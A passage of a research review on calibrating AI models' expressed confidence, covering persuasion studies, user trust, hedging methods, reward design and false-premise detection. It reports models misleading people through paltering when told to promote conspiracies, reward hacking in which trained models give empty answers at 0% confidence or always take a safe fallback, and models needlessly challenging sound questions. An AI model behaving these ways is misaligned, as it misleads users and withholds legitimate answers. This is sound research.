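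When GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy after being told to be truthful, it still had 64% of the effect it had without that instruction. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. GPT-5.2 was less compliant than GPT-4o, even without being told to be truthful. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average.

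These experiments don't show how much of the persuasion came from tone, because no group was given the same arguments in hedged form. The researchers also told the models to take a side, which most people don't do when they use a chatbot. How readily a model promotes a conspiracy theory depends on its developer and may have changed since these versions. The finding that people can be talked into a false belief about as easily as out of one is more likely to hold for newer models, since it held for several models from different developers.

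### Do people learn to discount a confident model?

Someone who uses the same model every day might learn not to take its confidence at face value. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that people can do this quickly under good conditions. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched a one-second animation of colored dots. They then received an AI system's answer about which color had more dots, along with its confidence as a percentage, and judged whether the answer was right. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the percentage was the only clue. After each judgment, participants learned whether they had been correct.

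Each of the 200 participants saw one of four versions of the system. One version was overconfident, with a typical confidence of about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. People who saw this version judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. Another version was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. The accuracy of people who saw that version rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never learned the pattern well.

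Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If c is the confidence the system states and v is the probability a person gives to its being right, then:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b measures the person's general trust in the system, and w measures how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. With the overconfident version, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average, while w rose from roughly 0.6 to 2.8. The table shows what those values imply.

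| Confidence the system stated | What a person made of it at first | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% likely to be right | 13% likely to be right |
| 88% | 86% likely to be right | 98% likely to be right |

The formula also shows why this kind of learning can't make up for a uniform tone. If a model sounds 88% sure every time, c is constant, so v is the same for every answer. An overconfident model whose tone varies with its accuracy is therefore more useful to an experienced reader than one that always sounds equally sure.

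Most people also don't find out immediately whether an answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. In their first experiment, 123 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

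| GPT-4.5's record in the first four conversations | Students who switched to its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the student was very unsure about the fifth question. The students had learned something from the feedback, but most still followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row. They knew its record was poor, since they rated the always-wrong model 5.6 on a seven-point scale of how often the advisor said something incorrect, compared with 3.0 for the always-right model.

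Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. The paper's summary figures for how often the model persuaded people are:

| | Consistently right model | Consistently wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The 21% is much lower than the 61% in the first experiment. One likely reason is that two of the later experiments ended with a question the participant felt confident about, and confident people were harder to persuade. The model was more persuasive when arguing for a true answer only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. In the first experiment, it persuaded people of false answers at least as often as of true ones (82% and 76%, a difference that could be due to chance).

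Jones and colleagues argue that everyday use is closer to the condition without feedback. People usually ask a model about things they don't know, and the results of advice about health, money or a career may take years to appear. The model in their experiments was told to be as persuasive as possible, so ordinary mistakes might be easier to notice. But this research gives little reason to expect that people will learn to discount a confident model just by using it more.

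Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Frequent users may have learned caution from experience, or they may differ from less frequent users in some other way.

### Hedges on correct answers

Hedges lowered readers' trust in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o mini and Copilot, and did so even when people saw only the opening words. Readers will probably respond to hedges from newer models in the same way. Whether that lower trust helps depends on how often the model is wrong, and error rates have changed a great deal since 2023.

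Kim and colleagues' data show both effects. Within each hedging group, they compared people's accuracy on answers with and without a hedge.

| Type of hedge | When the AI was right: no hedge → hedge | When the AI was wrong: no hedge → hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | about 92% → 89% | 44% → 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% → 83% | 33% → 48% |

An impersonal hedge lowered readers' accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 15 when the AI was wrong. If the same effects held for other models, hedging every answer this way would help readers only if more than about 43% of the answers were wrong. For first-person hedges, the threshold would be roughly 30%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they explain why randomly placed hedges helped with a search engine that was wrong half the time.

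If a model were wrong only 5% of the time, impersonal hedges on every answer would lower readers' accuracy by about 10 points. Hedging only the wrong answers would raise it by a little under 1 point. This average gain is small because there would be few wrong answers to catch. The estimate might be too low, because readers who learned that a hedge usually meant a mistake would probably check hedged answers more often than Kim and colleagues' participants did.

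## How can a model be trained to hedge in line with its confidence?

A developer can try to match a model's hedges to its confidence by changing its prompt, which takes the least work, rewriting its finished answers, training it on examples of good hedging, or retraining it with rewards, which takes the most. Any of these can make a model hedge more, but getting it to hedge on the right answers is harder. A model that added "possibly" to every answer would also sound less overconfident. A model whose wording always conveyed 50% confidence would get 0.75 on cMFG, the main faithfulness score, so a score near 0.75 is weak evidence on its own that a model's hedges match its confidence.

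### A more elaborate prompt

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten datasets and found, as earlier studies had, that telling a model to hedge when uncertain helps only a little. They then tried prompts based on metacognition, which is awareness of one's own thinking. They had a language model write instructions for other models, using three strategies:

- ask the model to reflect on its own confidence before answering;
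- describe the model as an agent that is good at judging its own confidence;
- give that description along with examples of hedges.

A developer adds one of these instructions to the system prompt, the standing text a model reads before the user's message. The model receives no measurement of its confidence, so it has to rely on whatever sense it has of its own uncertainty.

The third strategy worked best. The table shows cMFG on PopQA, a set of difficult trivia questions. Where there are two figures, each comes from instructions written by a different model.

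| Model | Told to hedge when uncertain | Examples of hedges, no self-awareness | Examples plus self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The researchers call the self-awareness part crucial, but at least about half of each gain came without it. None of the scores is above 0.75, which is too low to rule out that the models simply hedged more everywhere. People preferred the new answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time, so they liked the wording, but this doesn't show that the hedges were in the right places. Accuracy stayed about the same.

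Prompts designed to improve calibration don't necessarily improve faithfulness. The Fact-and-Reflection prompt has a model state relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. Adding it lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

### Rewriting a finished answer

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, left the model alone and edited its answers. They wanted the wording to match the chance that an answer is right, so their method needs some questions with known answers. (They also use the word "faithfulness", but for how little a reader's belief would have to change on learning whether the answer was right.) With the most effective of their three confidence signals, the method has five steps:

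1. Ask the question 20 times, group the answers by meaning, and keep one answer from the largest group.
2. Turn the size of that group into a distribution of confidence. If it contains 14 of the 20 answers, the distribution is Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 0.7.
3. Correct the mean using the questions with known answers. If answers with a mean of 0.7 were right only half the time, the correction lowers it to about 0.5.
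4. Search a list of hedges for the five that readers would take to mean something closest to the corrected distribution.
5. Give the answer and the five hedges to another language model, which rewrites the answer.

If m is the original mean and m′ the corrected one, the correction is:

log(m′ ÷ (1 − m′)) = b + w × log(m ÷ (1 − m))

This correction has the same form as the formula Li and Steyvers used to describe how people learn to interpret an AI system's confidence. Applying the correction in advance means readers don't have to learn the adjustment from experience.

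Across five open models and three datasets, the calibration error of the wording fell by an average of 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. The researchers measured this using three language models in place of human readers.

Uniform hedging could also produce a low calibration error. If w were 0, every answer would get the same corrected confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy, and the error would be close to zero. A comparison with a version that had no list of hedges provides better evidence. With the list, the confidence conveyed by the rewritten answers followed the corrected signal much more closely, so the editor did vary its hedges. But when w is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the 20 samples did.

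The model doesn't change, so the main risk to accuracy is that the editor alters the content of an answer. The larger drawback is having to generate 20 answers to every question.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, presents a method that rewrites the claim instead of adding a hedge. If a model asked for the largest city in the United States names Los Angeles, New York and Chicago on different runs, the method can combine the first two answers into "a coastal city", which is true and needs no hedge. The method uses questions with known answers to decide how vague the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy. A system could make every answer safe by making it vague enough, so the accuracy figures mean little without a measure of the detail lost. A vague answer can also hide the model's doubt, because the reader may not realize that the model was trying to name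 a city.

Researchers can also change the model's hidden states while it writes, which is called steering. Ji and colleagues (2025) treat uncertainty in wording as a feature they can turn up or down to reduce false claims. Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that steering requires access to the model's weights and probes chosen in advance, which makes it hard to extend to new settings. There is too little evidence to rank steering against the other methods.

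### Training on the model's own hedged answers

A developer can train the model to hedge correctly on its first attempt, which avoids repeated sampling at the time of use. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which requires a set of questions but not their correct answers.

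Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. The confidence in each answer is the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it. The method leaves out the answer itself because otherwise even an answer given only once would appear to have some support.

| Answer | Times given | Agreement among the other nine | Confidence | Hedge |
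|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 6 | 0.67 | likely |
| Sydney | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | almost impossible |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | impossible |

The hedges come from a scale of nine phrases, based on research into the probabilities that people attach to them. "Likely", for example, covers confidence from 0.55 to 0.70. Another language model adds the hedge to each answer, as in "It is likely that Canberra is the capital of Australia."

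All ten sentences then go into the training data, including the wrong ones. Seven of the ten still name Canberra, so the trained model should keep naming it about 70% of the time. The aim is to change how the model words its answers without changing which answers it gives.

Eikema and colleagues created their training data from 5,654 trivia questions in 15 hours. Training a model then took about two and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.58 on PopQA when told to hedge and 0.78 after the training. Across three sets of questions, the trained model's accuracy was up to 3.6 percentage points lower than that of the original model under a plain prompt.

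The trained model's score of 0.78 is only slightly above what uniform hedging would achieve, but the model didn't hedge uniformly. It used "impossible" in 34% of its PopQA answers, "almost impossible" in 20% and "certain" in 2%, with the other six phrases in between. If it had chosen hedges at random in the same proportions, it would have scored only about 0.63, by a rough calculation that places each phrase at the middle of its range. Its choice of hedge must therefore have depended on its confidence.

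The same figures show that the model called its own answer impossible or almost impossible more than half the time. One reply was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The model had only a weak guess and no better candidate, but a reader would take this as a firm denial, based on good evidence that someone else directed the film. "I don't know, but it might be Roger Michell" would have conveyed the model's uncertainty.

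Neither the faithfulness score nor the accuracy score detects the problem. The faithfulness score counts both a denial and a weak guess as low confidence. The accuracy score counts a reply as right if the correct name appears anywhere in it, even in a sentence that calls the answer impossible.

### Why a squared-error reward favors honest confidence

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's answers a reward and makes answers with higher rewards more likely. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected reward is p, whatever confidence the model states. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has the same expected reward whether the model claims to be 99% sure or 60% sure. The scheme also encourages guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized.

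Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that honest confidence pays. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Weighting these by their chances gives the expected reward:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

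The term (q − p)² is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore earns most by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
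| 100% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 |

The gap between q and c must be squared because using the gap itself as the penalty would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose an average of 0.42 by stating 70% but only 0.30 by stating 100%.

The reward for correct answers is also essential. With the squared penalty alone, an answer given with an accurate confidence of 70% would lose 0.21 on average, while an empty answer given with 0% confidence would lose nothing. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the penalty, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. The model was perfectly calibrated, but it hedged uniformly and got every question wrong.

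Other penalties that favor honest confidence can also lead a model to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Under a logarithmic penalty, such an answer has an expected reward of 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.31. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with this penalty almost always gave an invalid answer. A model trained with the squared penalty gave valid guesses and was right 34% of the time. On ordinary questions, however, the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this problem, and the model did only slightly worse than with the squared penalty.

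For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
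| HotpotQA | With squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | With squared penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that always stated 62% on HotpotQA would also have almost no calibration error, but its AUROC would be 0.50 and its Brier score about 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, so it did only slightly better than uniform hedging.

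The model also wrote an analysis of possible mistakes before it stated its confidence, but the reward affected calibration far more than this step did. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. A model trained for correctness alone still had an error of 0.34 when they asked it for the same analysis.

This method trains the model to state a number, so a developer who wants hedges has to add a step that turns the number into words.

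### Rewarding a model for judging itself

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, added that step and made faithfulness the main goal of training. Their model writes a confidence score after each sentence. During training, it answers each question several times, and the agreement among the answers gives an estimate of its intrinsic confidence in each sentence. The reward depends mostly on how well the scores match these estimates, and less on correctness, calibration and format.

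The new element is that the model also predicts how faithful its scores are. Suppose an answer has five sentences and four of the scores are close to the model's intrinsic confidence, so the actual share is 0.8. The quality of the prediction is:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A prediction of 0.9 gives a Z of 0.99, and a prediction of 0.3 gives 0.75. If the answer is more faithful than the average for that question, training multiplies its lead over the average by 1 + Z, or 1.99 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. Faithful answers therefore count for more if the model also judged them accurately.

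The researchers trained the model on only 2,000 trivia questions from PopQA. Half were those where, by the model's own estimate, its wording best matched its confidence, and half were those where the match was worst. After training, a separate language model turns the scores into hedges and can adapt them to the audience.

The table gives averages over ten datasets. Faithfulness is a version of cMFG adjusted for models whose confidence covers only part of the range.

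| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-judgment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
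| The same, with scores turned into hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The full method produced the most faithful hedging for both models and didn't reduce accuracy. Both models also did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61), which used only the MetaFaith prompt. People preferred the new hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context.

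It is less clear how much the self-judgment contributed. For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning without it did worse than no training, and this unusually poor result accounts for much of the gap between the two methods. The multiplier is also never below 1 and is often close to 2, so some of the gain might come from the extra weight this gives faithfulness overall. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy far more here than Eikema and colleagues had found with their models, which is a reason to test a method on several models before relying on it.

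On PopQA, the trained models' scores matched their intrinsic confidence about equally well at every confidence level. Uniform hedging can't explain this, because a single moderate hedge would fit only answers of medium confidence.

Another possible shortcut is for a model to learn to repeat the same answer every time and claim 100% confidence in it. This would make the model perfectly faithful, but by changing its confidence to match its words. The rewards for correctness and calibration discourage this when the repeated answer is wrong.

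### Rewarding a model for knowing when to stop

A model that is very unsure can also decline to answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c between the two for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". Attempting the task has a higher expected reward than the fallback only when the chance of success is greater than c, as with the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

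The rule is sound, but a model trained with ordinary methods can fail to learn it. Early in training, the model may succeed so rarely that the fallback gives a higher reward on nearly every task, so it learns to fall back every time. Because it then rarely makes an attempt, it gets almost no feedback showing that one could succeed. In a maze test, a model trained with one standard method ended up always choosing the safe exit at every value of c from 0.3 upwards.

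Arora and colleagues avoided this by training the model to maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

On a logarithmic scale, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so the pressure to succeed doesn't weaken as success becomes rarer.

Researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions that set one of five levels of caution. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious instruction cut the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model had avoided that many errors by declining to answer at random, it would have lost about 89% of its right answers too.

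The method also worked better than training a model with Damani and colleagues' reward and having it decline whenever its stated confidence was below a cutoff. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%, possibly because careful play kept the model in safer positions.

This training teaches a model when to answer but not how to choose between "probably" and "certainly", so a reader learns only that the model was confident enough to answer.

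### New subjects and longer answers

A method is more useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data, and in replies longer than a single fact.

| Method | New subjects | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith prompt | Raised average faithfulness across ten varied datasets | Replies of up to 250 tokens |
| Rewriting | Cut calibration error by 30% to 62% on datasets not used to fit the correction | Tested on short replies |
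| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions, but 0.66 and 0.67 across ten varied datasets | Repetitive hedges and sentence structures |
| Squared-error reward | Calibration error of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA | One number for the whole answer |
| Self-judgment reward | At least 0.80 on each of ten datasets | Scores each sentence; 0.82 and 0.87 on mathematics problems after rewriting |
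| Fallback reward | Some transfer from mathematics to unanswerable questions in other fields | Games of up to 12 moves |

The self-judgment reward has the best evidence on both counts, but its results on long answers depend on how the researchers estimated intrinsic confidence. Gani and colleagues found that different ways of estimating confidence gave conflicting results for the same long reasoning texts, so a model trained to match one estimate might not match another. A worked mathematics solution is also an unusual kind of long answer, so success on it may not carry over to a biography or a medical explanation.

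Training a model on one subject can impair its answers on others. Damani and colleagues trained one version of their model on mathematics after showing it some example analyses of uncertainty. On other subjects, it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on mathematics with the correctness reward alone. Adding one line to the prompt, an instruction not to insert numbers arbitrarily, raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

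All of the training experiments used language models with 1.7 billion to 13 billion parameters. Larger models may have better information about their own errors, which would make the same rewards more effective, but these experiments can't confirm that.

### Confidence in the answer is not confidence in the premise

These methods all adjust a model's wording to its confidence in an answer, or to the chance that the answer is right, but none separately estimates whether the question's premise is true.

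A model can explain a false premise the same way every time, as with the question about the Great Wall. If it always said that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it is the country's largest city, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would assign a confidence of 1.0 and train the model to say it is certain. The self-judgment method would also treat high scores for those sentences as faithful. The rewriting method would lower the stated confidence only as much as for any other answer the model repeats every time.

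A reward for correctness could help if the training data included questions with false premises and counted rejecting the premise as the right answer. Trivia and mathematics questions mostly have sound premises, so they give a model little practice at this. The fallback reward might teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked why Sydney is the capital of Australia. That would avoid a false explanation, but the person asking would still believe that Sydney is the capital.

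## How could tone be trained to fit the premise of a question?

A developer would have to train a model to judge the premise separately from the answer, because a model can be rightly sure of what follows from a false assumption. When someone asks why Sydney is the capital of Australia, an explanation can be right only if Sydney is the capital:

chance that the reply is right = chance that the premise is true × chance that the explanation is right if the premise is true

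Suppose a model is 90% sure that, if Sydney were the capital of Australia, its size would be the reason. If the premise has a 1% chance of being true, a reply that gives size as the reason has a 0.9% chance of being right. A model that expresses 90% confidence in that reply has left out the probability of the premise.

This fits Wagner's finding that answer confidence barely separates sound questions from those with false presuppositions.

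### Checking premises only when an alarm goes off

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to check the premise. Wagner tested a prompt that told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering, using 120 questions with false presuppositions and 120 sound ones from the Reddit collection CREPE. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the false presuppositions. With the new prompt, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. The instruction made the model more likely to object, but no better at telling which premises were false. In response to one sound question, it claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

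Wagner then used a hidden-state readout, trained on other questions, to score each question before the model answered. The 35% of questions that scored as most suspect got the checking prompt, and the rest got the ordinary one.

| Questions that got the checking prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises challenged | Llama-3.1-8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound questions challenged |
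|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% that the readout flagged | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

For Llama, the ratio of correct to mistaken challenges rose from 1.3 to 3.0, so the share of challenges aimed at false premises rose from 56% to 75%. Wagner overstates this gain by describing it as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges.

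Those shares also depend on half the questions containing a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues estimated that only about 13% of real chatbot questions do. At that rate, 16% of Llama's challenges would be justified if it checked every question, and still only 31% if it checked only when the alarm went off.

Even a justified challenge can contain a wrong correction. In an automatic comparison, only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false presuppositions matched CREPE's own corrections. Some of the others were right but worded differently, so the share of correct challenges is probably higher.

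A developer might want a guarantee that few false presuppositions get through. Wagner set the limit at 15%, chose an alarm threshold on one group of questions and tested it on another. With Qwen2.5-14B, 8 of 77 false presuppositions (10%) got through, but in a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, so the model failed. The other four models passed, but in a final test they could answer only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. When Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions of the questions, each of these four models passed only about half the time.

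### What checking costs ordinary questions

Wang and colleagues measured the downsides of several other ways to check premises. They scored each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a clear and accurate correction of a false presupposition or, if the question was sound, a normal answer with no needless doubt. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's average scores on questions about cancer, calculated from the published breakdown, and a combined score weighted as if 13% of questions had a false presupposition.

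| Method | False presuppositions | Sound questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for an answer | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Ask first whether the question contains a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Prompt tuned on false presuppositions only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

Asking first would beat the plain request only if more than about 60% of questions contained a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the fact-checking step, which tends to reject any presupposition it can't confirm. Letting the model reason for longer made this worse. Gemini accepted 38 of 116 true presuppositions about cancer without reasoning and 25 with it.

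The prompt tuned on both kinds of question is more encouraging. With it, Gemini fully corrected 50% of false presuppositions, up from 29%, and still answered 96% of sound questions normally. Its combined score is about the same as the plain request's, but a developer who thinks missing a cancer myth is worse than needlessly doubting a sound question would have reason to prefer it.

Capable models may also need less help than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, a plain request "rarely rejects a false presupposition", but in the full results Gemini fully corrected 70% of the false presuppositions in CREPE without being asked to look for them. Asking it to look for them first raised this to 81%, but Gemini then wholly or mostly rejected 60% of the sound questions.

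### Training a model to notice bad premises

Training on examples can go wrong in the same way if the sound questions come from a different source than the ones with false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on cancer questions with false presuppositions, mixed with sound questions about school science. Afterwards it challenged 89% of the false presuppositions about cancer, but also 100% of the sound questions about cancer. It had probably learned to object whenever a question mentioned cancer. When they trained it on CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, this shortcut wasn't available, and the share of false presuppositions that it fully corrected fell from 20% to 13%.

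In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) avoided the shortcut by building both kinds of question from the same description of a picture. A program picks out a detail, such as the color of a car, and writes one question that assumes the real color and another that assumes a wrong one. They trained a model on example replies and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts and sound reasoning. The gains were modest. When the model judged a premise to be true, it was right 74.9% of the time, up from 70.9%, and when it judged a premise to be false, it was right 86.2% of the time, up from 84.0%.

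Training a model to spot one kind of flaw may not help it spot another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a model trained to reject false questions about valid pictures. On reasonable questions about invalid pictures, the model's rate of unsupported answers rose from 45% to 74%. This was a single training run, but the result is a reason to test any such method on flaws the model wasn't trained on.

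It is also unclear whether models mainly need to get better at detecting false premises or at mentioning them. In *RPCBench* (2026), a test built on requests for recommendations, 11 models detected only 52% of flawed premises on average, but usually responded sensibly to the flaws they found. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often failed to mention errors they could recognize. The eight models it tested corrected 80% to 99% of 300 false claims when each claim stood alone. When the same claims appeared inside a routine task, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 96% to 10% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 99% to 68%. Some of the drop occurred because the tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments. The two results are compatible if the flaws in *RPCBench* were harder to spot, and they suggest that training should include both subtle errors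 and obvious ones inside tasks.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to restore corrections without retraining. They averaged the difference in a model's hidden states between cases where it corrected a claim and cases where it went along with the same claim. Adding this average to Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states as it wrote raised its correction rate from 0% to 58% on claims it had not corrected before. But the method makes the same change whether a claim is true or false, so it would also need testing on true claims.

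Reinforcement learning can also teach a range of responses to a flawed question. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, removed or altered a necessary fact in about 30% of their training problems and gave these rewards:

| Response to a problem with a missing fact | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the unknown fact | 0.6 |
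| States that the problem can't be solved | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and gives a definite answer | −0.3 |
| Makes up the fact without saying so | −1.0 |

Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on 274 new problems after this training, compared with 8.7 after training on complete problems alone. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics was slightly lower, at 91.5% rather than 93.9%. The test favors the method because it used the same categories as the rewards, and a missing number is a different flaw from a false belief. But the study shows that a model can learn to handle flawed questions without losing much accuracy on good ones.

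### A proposal: questions that differ only in the premise

No published study appears to have trained a model on both the direction and the strength of its response to a premise. The following design is an untested proposal based on the results above.

1. **Write matched questions.** Each set uses the same wording except for the premise, which ranges from settled truth to settled falsehood. Some of the true premises should sound false.
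2. **Estimate plausibility.** Experts estimate the probability p that each premise is true, using published evidence.
3. **Score the wording.** Readers who don't know p see the reply and estimate how likely the premise is. Their average estimate is r. It gives the direction of the reply (above or below 0.5) and its strength (the distance from 0.5). A language model could do most of this scoring if its estimates matched those of human readers.
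4. **Reward a match.** The reward is 1 − (r − p)², minus a penalty if the reply leans against a sound premise.
5. **Check the content separately.** A firm "no" followed by a wrong correction shouldn't earn full reward, and neither should a bad explanation of a true premise.
6. **Hold out whole topics.** If the training data include questions about sleep, the test shouldn't.

Most premises in the training data should be sound, as they are in real conversations. The same premises should appear in "why" questions, direct requests to check them and routine tasks. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models challenge a false claim less often when the request takes it more firmly for granted, so the data should also vary in how firmly requests assume their premises.

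The penalty is for cases like one reported in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Perplexity rejected the premise and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and got the answer right. A model should search when asked about recent events, but if it hasn't, it can at least avoid a flat denial.

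Suppose every premise is either true or false and a model gives one a 30% chance of being true. Without a penalty, its average loss is lowest, at 0.21, if it conveys 30%. A penalty of 0.2 raises that loss to 0.27, because there is a 30% chance that the premise is true and the penalty applies. Treating the matter as open would give a loss of 0.25, so the model would learn to say that it can't confirm the claim. If it gave the premise only a 20% chance, leaning against it would still be better (0.20 compared with 0.25). The penalty therefore reduces wrong denials but makes the model slightly less honest about its mild doubts. A developer who objected to this could drop the penalty, include more surprising truths in the training data and report wrong denials separately.

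The test also needs a second turn in which the user responds. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep a correct answer when a user merely insisted it was wrong. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving in by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting its own wrong answers when shown good evidence also fell, by 49 to 54 points. A model trained to reject false premises could likewise become less responsive to good evidence, so some users in the test should offer real evidence and others only pressure.

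### One matched set

The questions in this set have the form "Why does vitamin D …?" or "Why does vitamin C …?" The percentages are illustrative. In practice, experts would provide them.

| Premise | Vitamin D | Vitamin C |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents rickets | 100% | 0% |
| Prevents scurvy | 0% | 100% |
| Poisons rats | 100% | 0% |
| Prevents respiratory infections | 50% | 20% |

Large doses of vitamin D poison rats, and some rat poisons contain it, so that premise is surprising but true. Rickets and scurvy each appear once in a true premise and once in a false one, and so do the two vitamins. A program that only counted words would do no better than chance on those four questions. To answer them well, a model has to know which vitamin prevents which disease.

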